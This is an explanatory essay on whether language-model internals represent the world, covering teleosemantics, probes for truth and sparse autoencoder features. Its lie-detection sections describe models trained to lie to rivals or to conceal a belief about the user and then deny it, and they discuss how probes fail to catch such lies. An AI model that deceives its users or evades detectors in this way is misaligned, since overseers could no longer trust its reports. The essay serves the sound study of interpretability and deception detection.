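Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to an algorithm like this. The consumer is the step that uses the list to predict neighbouring words, and it succeeds if the word appears in those surroundings. Mallory concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. It is also a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, Millikan's term for one that both describes a situation and directs a response to it.

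Mallory's conclusion seems right for an algorithm that only predicts neighbours. But a large language model has many layers, and training may select a part of the model for something other than what it selects the whole model for. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but a heart still has the function of pumping blood. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training on token prediction that it only predicts tokens.

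Williams describes how a map of real places could help with prediction. If the text suggests that its writer is bad at geography, a model could start from the true capital and adjust its prediction towards a likely mistake. But it could also rely directly on which words usually occur together, and the training score doesn't require either method.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that in limited domains pre-training alone can select for states about the world, because predicting some texts involves tasks that have their own standards of success. For example, directions are good only if they lead to the right place. But pre-training never checks whether they do. This didn't matter for Othello-GPT, because every move in the random games it was trained on was legal, so predicting the next move never conflicted with following the rules. People's writing about places does contain mistakes, and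 pre-training rewards a model for reproducing them.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for this reason that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what the training score directly rewards, but it goes too far as a claim about every state in the model, unless pre-training can't give a part any function more specific than helping with prediction. A map that stores two numbers for each city may help to predict thousands of sentences. It can be this compact partly because the cities lie on the surface of the Earth, which is a reason to mention places when explaining why the map works. But a compact map of Middle-earth would help to predict Tolkien's text in the same way, so compactness isn't enough to show that a state is about anything real.

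### What human raters add

Developers usually train a chatbot further after pre-training. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. If the raters prefer true answers, this training favours an answer partly because it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can give states inside the model functions that concern the world. Williams agrees that such a model's task can include getting facts right, whereas a purely pre-trained model's task is to produce probable text.

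*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts that this stage changes what the model represents, but holds that the model then represents human beliefs. A rater who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the answer "Sydney". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects similarly that the training's connection to the world comes from the raters. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from organisms that selection shaped for feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less when selection is for acceptable language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can change the texts and ratings however they like, so nothing guarantees that the model stays connected to the truth.

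Shea's theory gives this objection some support. The rater's opinion triggers the reward here, just as touching the coin did in CoinRun, and the truth helps only when the rater knows it.

But the argument would also apply to children. A teacher marks a geography test by what the teacher believes, and a child who answers a question about Canberra correctly may never have been there. Hardly anyone concludes that the child's belief is about the teacher's opinions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, summarises a similar point from Coelho Mollo and Millière, that people often have only indirect links to the things they talk about.

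The comparison is imperfect because a child who has walked around a town can understand Canberra as somewhere one could walk around too, while a text-only model has no such experience. The marking may also serve a different purpose. Schools want pupils to know where places are, and would correct a teacher who had it wrong. A company's training looks more like a school's if the company checks its raters' answers against reliable sources and corrects them. But if it cares only about which answers people like, "what raters believe" is a more plausible content, and "what raters like" may be better still.

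So two chatbots with the same maps inside them could have different histories of selection, and anyone applying a theory based on history would have to look at how each company trained its chatbot. For most models, outsiders don't have that information.

Both sides can accept that the models are useful or intelligent. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand something without having states directed at the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think some models have such states, don't conclude that those models understand anything. A separate question is what a language model represents as a whole, in the way that a scientific model represents a pendulum. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, answers that it represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define.

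### One structure, many domains

One might point out that the map has the same shape as the world, instead of asking what caused a state or what training rewarded. Two structures *correspond* if we can pair their parts so that relations within one match relations within the other. If f pairs each internal state with a place, then whenever states a and b stand in some internal relation, f(a) and f(b) must stand in the matching relation. For instance, having a larger number in one position might match being further north.

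Cognitive scientists already explain some animal behaviour like this. Rats have *place cells*, each of which is most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the surroundings. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short way to a goal.

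But the same structure can correspond to many things. Five internal states in order of activity correspond to five cities from south to north, but also to five songs by date and five people by height. If we allow any relation, however artificial, a structure corresponds to every collection with the right number of members. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, which wouldn't make the frog's brain represent the asteroids.

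Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system must succeed at its task because those relations match the ones outside. The frog fails the second condition because the asteroids have nothing to do with catching flies.

There is some evidence for the first condition in language models. Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and found a step that adds a particular list of numbers to the model's activity, turning "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was about to say "China" could produce "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases for capitals, so this can't be the whole mechanism, but the result suggests that some models use a consistent relation between countries and their capitals.

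The second condition is harder to test because places and the words about them are structured so similarly. Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal map to fit the real geography better, separately adjusting it to fit the word statistics better, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. For a purely pre-trained model, better performance means producing more probable text. For one trained on ratings of accuracy, it means giving true answers more often. Chen and colleagues adjusted only the map's fit with geography, and they marked answers as true or false even though their models had only learned to predict text.

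This experiment is good for testing whether a model represents places or word patterns, wherever the two differ, but less useful for testing whether it represents places or people's beliefs about them. For that, researchers would need cities that people are consistently wrong about, and some reason to expect the model to be right about those cities.

Beckmann and colleagues think the taxi model meets the requirements, because its internal map matches the streets and the model uses the map to choose turns. With 4,516 intersections, the layout is also very unlikely to match another town's by chance. This detail therefore rules out many of the rival domains that could fit a list of five cities.

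It doesn't rule out rivals that have the same layout for a reason, such as the stored map used in training. The training routes were random walks over a map of Manhattan, stored in a computer as points and connections. If the city closed a street, the model would be out of date about Manhattan but still right about the stored map. Its success in training depended on the stored map, and on the streets only because someone had copied them correctly into that map.

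### When different models agree

Another argument that the structure inside large models comes from the world is that different models arrive at the same structure. Huh and colleagues propose this in the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, for models that learn from images as well as from text. This would bear on whether the maps represent places or words, since an image model has no word statistics to copy.

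Researchers measure the agreement by giving two models matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, and comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. Global measures use the similarities between all the inputs. A local measure counts how many of each input's k nearest neighbours in one model are also among its k nearest in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why larger models can score higher on similarity even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values in each layer's activity. With n inputs and width d, the chance score on a standard global measure grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models look more alike if the number of inputs stays the same. The local measure, which compares each input's k nearest neighbours, has a chance score of k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend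 on width. With 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours, that is about 1%.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling:

1. Mix up which input in one model goes with which input in the other, so that any real relationship disappears.
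2. Calculate the score again, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Repeat this many times to find out how high a score chance can produce.
4. Treat a real score below a chosen cut-off, such as the top 5% of the shuffled scores, as zero, and rescale the scores above it so that perfect agreement is still 1.

This correction mainly removed the growing agreement on global measures. Text and image models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied the same correction to a range of measures.

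The remaining agreement is real, and the simplest explanation is that photographs and captions both depend on the things they show, so models trained on either pick up some of the same relations. The agreement makes it less likely that a text model's neighbourhoods are just an oddity of language, but it is evidence only about what the models track. A text model could represent only which words appear together and still agree with an image model, because people write about cats and dogs together for some of the same reasons that cats and dogs look alike. Agreement about neighbours is also compatible with more possible domains than agreement about distances would be, since many different maps have the same neighbours.

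Landau and Keren distinguish a modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on shared statistical structure, from a strong version, that they increasingly recover the structure of reality. They object to inferring the strong version from the modest one. Justifying that inference would require identifying the states that carry content, explaining how those states contribute to success and failure, and showing what they do inside the model. Landau and Keren also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any particular task. Beckmann and colleagues could avoid that difficulty because their model has only one task, getting a taxi across Manhattan. But a chatbot can use the same state to give directions, write a novel set in Warsaw, or imitate someone who thinks Warsaw is in Russia.

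## Probes for truth: what is true or what people say is true

A chatbot that imitates someone who thinks Warsaw is in Russia will write that Warsaw is in Russia. Its internal activity may still differ from when it writes something true, and a probe that detected the difference could flag the sentence as false. Finding states for "Warsaw" and "Russia" wouldn't be enough because, as Chalmers points out, a system can believe, want or suppose the same thing.

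Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* why such a probe would be useful. Training on human text or raters' opinions rewards a model for some false answers, however capable it is. But keeping track of what is true helps with many tasks, so the model may do so even when it writes something false.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that can tell them apart will predict the next words better. The paper's small test model first memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true statements from false ones along a single direction in its activity.

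The true statements in ordinary examples have many other properties in common. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also widely believed, likely to occur in text, and what a helpful assistant would say. A probe trained on statements like this could be responding to any of these properties.

### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, in which nobody tells the probe which statements are true. It works like this:

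1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Give both versions to the model and record its activity at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
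4. Train a linear probe to turn the activity for the two versions into two numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻, which should be the probabilities that each version is true.

The training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, since a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. A probe could satisfy this by always answering 0.5 and 0.5, so the second term penalises that with a loss of 0.25. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and 1 and 0 give zero. But 0 and 1 also give zero, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

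CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found something that stayed the same when the model's answers got worse.

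### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues had argued that few properties other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions is. Take any such property, for instance mentioning an animal, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. If a probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, its loss is

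[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

So a probe that outputs "yes" for every question about animals and "no" for all the others gets a perfect score. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way with exactly the same loss as the original.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make a similar point with probabilities. For any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

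Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

"True and commonly believed" therefore passes the test just as well as "true" does. Adding the other laws of probability would exclude some properties, but far from all.

These proofs show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, which CCS normally did well. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the probes learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

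They then replaced the random words with an opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

In a third experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion of the new text. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

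*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, and that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that their probes tracked Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could succeed by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. The experiment shows that the probes weren't tracking the review, but it doesn't show what they were tracking instead.

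### Adding the word "not"

Labels rule out irrelevant distinctions, such as "banana" versus "shed", but not properties that accompany truth in the training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt some probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements about cities, animals and other topics. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised their accuracy on the negated versions to 53% to 60%.

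A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so accuracy well below that suggests these probes had learned something. They were probably responding to something like whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not" in the sentence.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this with simple statements and their negations. Negation also separates truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama-2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", sorted true from false Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some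 of the sets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated.

Marks and Tegmark also changed the activity along the truth direction and measured how far this shifted the model's true-or-false output. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled a false statement true as confidently as it labeled a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-weight model, their best direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because likelihood and truth went together in the statements used. The transfer between topics is therefore better evidence than this test that the direction concerns truth.

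Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, later reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. They found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that reverses under negation, and that training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that a probe's output often shifts with context that shouldn't affect whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with the uncontroversial statements they used.

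### How far the probes generalise now

Most recent work uses these probes to look for lies, usually defined as statements the speaker believes to be false. But *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss the deception.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones gets 0. In Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the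 other four. The probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when it was prompted to play a dishonest person, so the user expected a false statement.

A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them, so the model's activity does contain a general direction, though training on one kind of example doesn't reliably find it. But the general direction may have little effect inside the model. Pushing the activity along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers more, while pushing it along the general direction made the model do slightly worse.

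von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what existing probes track by setting truth against one rival property at a time:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **A character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
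- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

They also tested role-play by comparing true and false answers given under the same instruction, such as to play a flat-earther. The table shows AUROC in Llama 3.3 for four earlier probes and, in the last row, their own.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
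|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

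The most striking result is in the compliance column, where a score of 0.032 means that the probe nearly always gave the higher score to the wrong answer in the right brackets. The new probe's perfect score there is unsurprising, because its training included correct answers that disobeyed instructions. Its 0.976 on role-play is more impressive, since it wasn't trained on any of these characters. But the list of rivals is probably incomplete. In another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the other three tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 on role-play.

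Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily such a result can mislead. In this experiment, the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling the number to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true number t and the rewarded answer a are always the same. A probe trained only on allies therefore gets identical examples and identical labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or an answer probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, a = 1 − t, so for any such probe

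AUROC for a = 1 − AUROC for t.

One model learned to lie to rivals every time. In its last layer, a truth probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, which could suggest that the model no longer represented the true number. A probe trained on both scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples and may only have been detecting a copy of the number from the prompt. Pushing the model's activity along this second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little evidence that the model uses that direction.

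Lies a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption that the user is female. The models mentioned it in their written reasoning but denied it when asked. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest. Guessing scores 50%.

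| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive | 85% | 52% |
| Probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid because researchers can confirm that a detector has caught a lie only if they already know what the model believes, and learning that requires another way to detect lies.

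Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known 2025 result in which a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After they fixed an error in how the released code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other checks.

### Two kinds of reporter

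Somebody knew the right answer in all of these tests, but people would most like to use truth probes on questions that nobody can answer. For those questions, it matters whether a probe is a *direct translator*, which reports what the model itself represents as true, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude.

The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees to illustrate the difference. People have some way of deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake will fool them. A model that predicts what people write needs to capture this way of deciding, including its mistakes, because people will call the fake a tree. Whether the thing really is a tree matters much less for predicting what they write.

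Suppose a researcher trains a reporter on 1,000 objects, labelling each one by looking at it. If none of the objects are fakes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same 1,000 answers, so the labels can't favour either. The coin that always lay at the end of the level posed the same problem. If 20 of the objects are fakes that fool the researcher, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 98% of them. Collecting more labels from the same researcher would strengthen the case for the human simulator, even though it is wrong about the fakes.

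Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have features for what many groups and famous people believe, since these features help to predict text. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a search for consistency could find any of these sets of beliefs.

Researchers can test some of these rivals with new examples. They can use common misconceptions to separate what is true from what most people believe, provided that experts know better, and mistaken users to separate it from what the user thinks. The role-play test cannot rule out "what the assistant would normally say", because von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the model got wrong when it was not playing a character. On the remaining questions, the assistant's normal answer is always true. Separating the two would take questions that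 the assistant normally gets wrong even though something inside the model represents the right answer, and these are hard to identify.

Instead of truth, a probe might track what the best-informed people would conclude after checking as carefully as they can. Nobody can test this directly, because it would take an example that these people get wrong, and then nobody could label it correctly. Researchers can imitate the situation by hiding evidence from the labeller and seeing which answer the probe gives. Evidence from a related problem is somewhat encouraging. As Jayabahu notes, Mallen and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on truthful contexts, which could have followed either the correct answer or the model's output, usually followed the correct answer in the middle layers. But this might not carry over to questions that are too hard for everyone.

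Some answers also become available later. The forum post reports Collin Burns's argument that a list of answers to questions beyond human ability would be enough to pick out the direct translator. In mathematics, a computer proof checker can supply a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But an answer that experts already expected wouldn't separate the two reporters very well, and proof checkers can't check claims about physical objects such as trees.

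The post also suggests that a direct translator would be hard to find inside a network, even if the translator has a short description. Working out what is "actually a tree" from a model's very different internal picture of the world might take a lot of computation, and a network that never needed to do this in training may not have learned how.

One could instead look for the state that guides the model's actions. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own tips. Similarly, a state that guides a model's actions is a better candidate for what the model believes than a state that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Looking for the guiding state helps when the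 actions succeed or fail because of how things really are. But if a person judges the results by looking, a papier-mâché tree earns the same reward as a real one, and the state that guides the model may be the one that predicts the person's verdict, not whether the tree is real.

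## Labelled features: what "this feature means horse" claims

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as truth, and looks for it in a network's activity. With a *sparse autoencoder*, researchers first split the activity into thousands or millions of parts, called features, and then look for words to describe each one.

Many of a network's units respond to unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars, so researchers don't simply label the units. The usual explanation is that a network needs more features than it has units, and can fit them in by representing each feature as a direction across many units. These directions interfere little if they are nearly at right angles and only a few features are active at once.

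### From activity to label

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity of a larger one from a few parts at a time. Let x be the list of numbers that a researcher records in one layer of the larger network for one token.

1. The autoencoder calculates how active each feature is, using f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i), where e_i and b_i are learned numbers. For most features the result is 0.
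2. It rebuilds the activity as x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i and c is a constant list.
3. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalises activity in the features, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each token with few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the copy, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

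The formula has no term for meaning or for what the larger network does with its activity. Training selects these directions because a few of them at a time can rebuild the activity, and whether they match anything a person has a word for is an empirical question.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active at once on average, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity.

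To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most. For one feature, these were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and it fitted all the strong ones well. On average, this was also the most active feature for the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text.

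They also tested the label by *steering*, or fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* also describes the model's answers turning to the bridge. Steering is better evidence for the label than activation alone, because the label came from texts where the feature was active and the steering used prompts where it wasn't.

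The tests mostly measure how likely the bridge is to be relevant when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably the feature responds when the bridge comes up. They also found that weak activations fit the label less well, and that some occur for other San Francisco landmarks. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. One reader suggested ignoring any activity below about half the maximum.

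Templeton and colleagues mention four possible explanations for weak activity at another landmark. The model may be uncertain, the feature may cover related things, the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or the label may be slightly wrong. Ignoring activity below a cut-off would make the label fit better, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right or help with a feature that responds strongly to the wrong thing.

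The researchers did better with a feature that responded to a misspelled variable in a computer program. It ignored the same misspelling in ordinary English, so "typo" was the wrong label. It also responded to division by zero, so "typo in code" was too narrow, and they settled on "error in code". When they turned the feature far down for a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. When they turned it up for a correct program, the model produced an error message. It was treating a correct program as faulty, which looks very much like misrepresentation, although the researchers caused it.

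### A horse feature and a cow at night

Suppose a feature is active for 1,000 pictures, of which 970 show horses and 30 show cows at night. The feature might mean "horse or cow at night", or it might mean *horse* and the network might be mistaken about the 30 cows. This is the disjunction problem again. According to the online dialogue that applied teleosemantics to neural networks, correlations aren't enough to tell which is right, since both descriptions fit the same 1,000 pictures.

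If a network sometimes makes mistakes about horses, its real horse feature won't correlate perfectly with horses. A researcher who searches for features by how cleanly they correlate with a concept could therefore find the right feature and reject it as a mixture, or prefer another feature that happens to avoid the network's mistakes.

A feature for Santa Claus is a more extreme case of the problem, because Santa Claus has never existed, so the feature can't correlate with him. It correlates with what people write about him, but a child who believes in Santa Claus believes in a man who brings presents, not in a pattern of writing.

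The dialogue suggests asking what training selected the feature for, which gives researchers a reason to study how the feature developed as well as what it does in the finished network.

This is hard to apply if training doesn't select for any single component. Suppose one unit responds to horses and submarines, a second to horses and cows at night, and a third to horses and tarantula legs. If later layers output "horse" only when all three are active, the network will classify all of these correctly. No single unit has the function of recognising horses, and the second unit's response to cows causes no errors.

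This is a strong objection to assigning a function to every unit, but a weaker one to assigning a function to a direction. The sum of the three units is highest for horses, and an autoencoder might find that sum. A researcher could also remove the feature from copies of the network saved at different stages of training and see which answers got worse. If the network became worse at recognizing horses and better at recognizing cows at night, training kept the feature because it helped with horses, even though it caused errors on cows. But this comparison works only if the training data included cows at night.

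One reader of the dialogue proposed using future selection instead. If someone points out the cow's horns and the feature then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response counts as a mistake. This works for a system that keeps learning, but if developers never train a network again, we would have to ask what further training would have done, and the answer may depend on which training we imagine.

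Another reply relies on the predictions a feature causes, not on selection. Suppose a cow at night activates the feature and the network then predicts a horse's face when the light comes on. The network is wrong, whatever its history. If it instead predicts an even chance of brown fur or black and white patches, the feature may mean "horse or cow at night".

This seems the more useful reply for anyone studying a trained network. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and we can check them against the token that follows. If the model gives a high probability to "neighed" and the text continues with "mooed", we can call that a bad prediction without a theory of content. This answers the objection that the reply only moves the question, since something must also determine what a prediction is a prediction of. The reply works less well when the writer also mistook the cow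 for a horse, because the model's mistaken prediction then comes true.

Both replies suggest observations that could separate the two labels. For a network that completes and describes pictures, they would include these:

| Observation | "Horse", wrongly applied | "Horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| The picture stays dark, but a caption identifies the cow | Activity falls | Activity stays the same |
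| The dark cow has clearly visible horns | Activity is weaker | Activity is as strong as for other dark cows |
| The picture shows a donkey at night | The feature is often active | The feature is inactive |
| The network completes a half-hidden dark cow | It draws a horse | It draws a cow |
| A researcher turns the feature up for an empty field | Horses appear | Horses or dark cows appear |
| A researcher removes the feature for dark cows | Descriptions improve | Descriptions get worse or stay the same |

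The caption is a better test than brightening the picture because it adds evidence about the animal without changing the darkness. Brightening the picture should reduce the activity whichever reading is right, since a cow in daylight is neither a horse nor a cow at night.

The results might also conflict. The feature could respond to all dark cows equally while later layers treat them all as horses. Then the information the feature carries would favour the mixed label, but the way later layers use it would favour "horse". Even if every row favoured "horse", the results would not rule out some other labels, such as "thing that people would call a horse", because horns and captions would also influence people's judgements.

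### Different autoencoders, different features

All of this assumes that there is one feature to ask about. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers get coarser or finer features depending on their own choices, a problem called feature splitting, and that there is no principled way to decide which features are right.

The features can differ even when all those choices are fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two features had similar directions both for reading the activity and for rebuilding it, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case, where 1 means identical. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000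 features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights. Across nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

A feature can have a good label and still not reappear in a second autoencoder. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

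These figures depend on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a type that keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token. They found more agreement with the older type, whose loss function is given above. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of that older type had found that over 90% of features were shared. Templeton and colleagues also used the older type, but their autoencoders were far larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of features grows. So we can't tell from these results how likely the bridge feature is to reappear.

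Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old language model. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time, though most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The figure isn't directly comparable with 42% because their matching rule was looser, ignoring the directions for reading activity.

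The unstable features mattered less. Removing them damaged the copy and the model's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. The word "substring", meaning a fragment of a word, appeared in the automatically written labels for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

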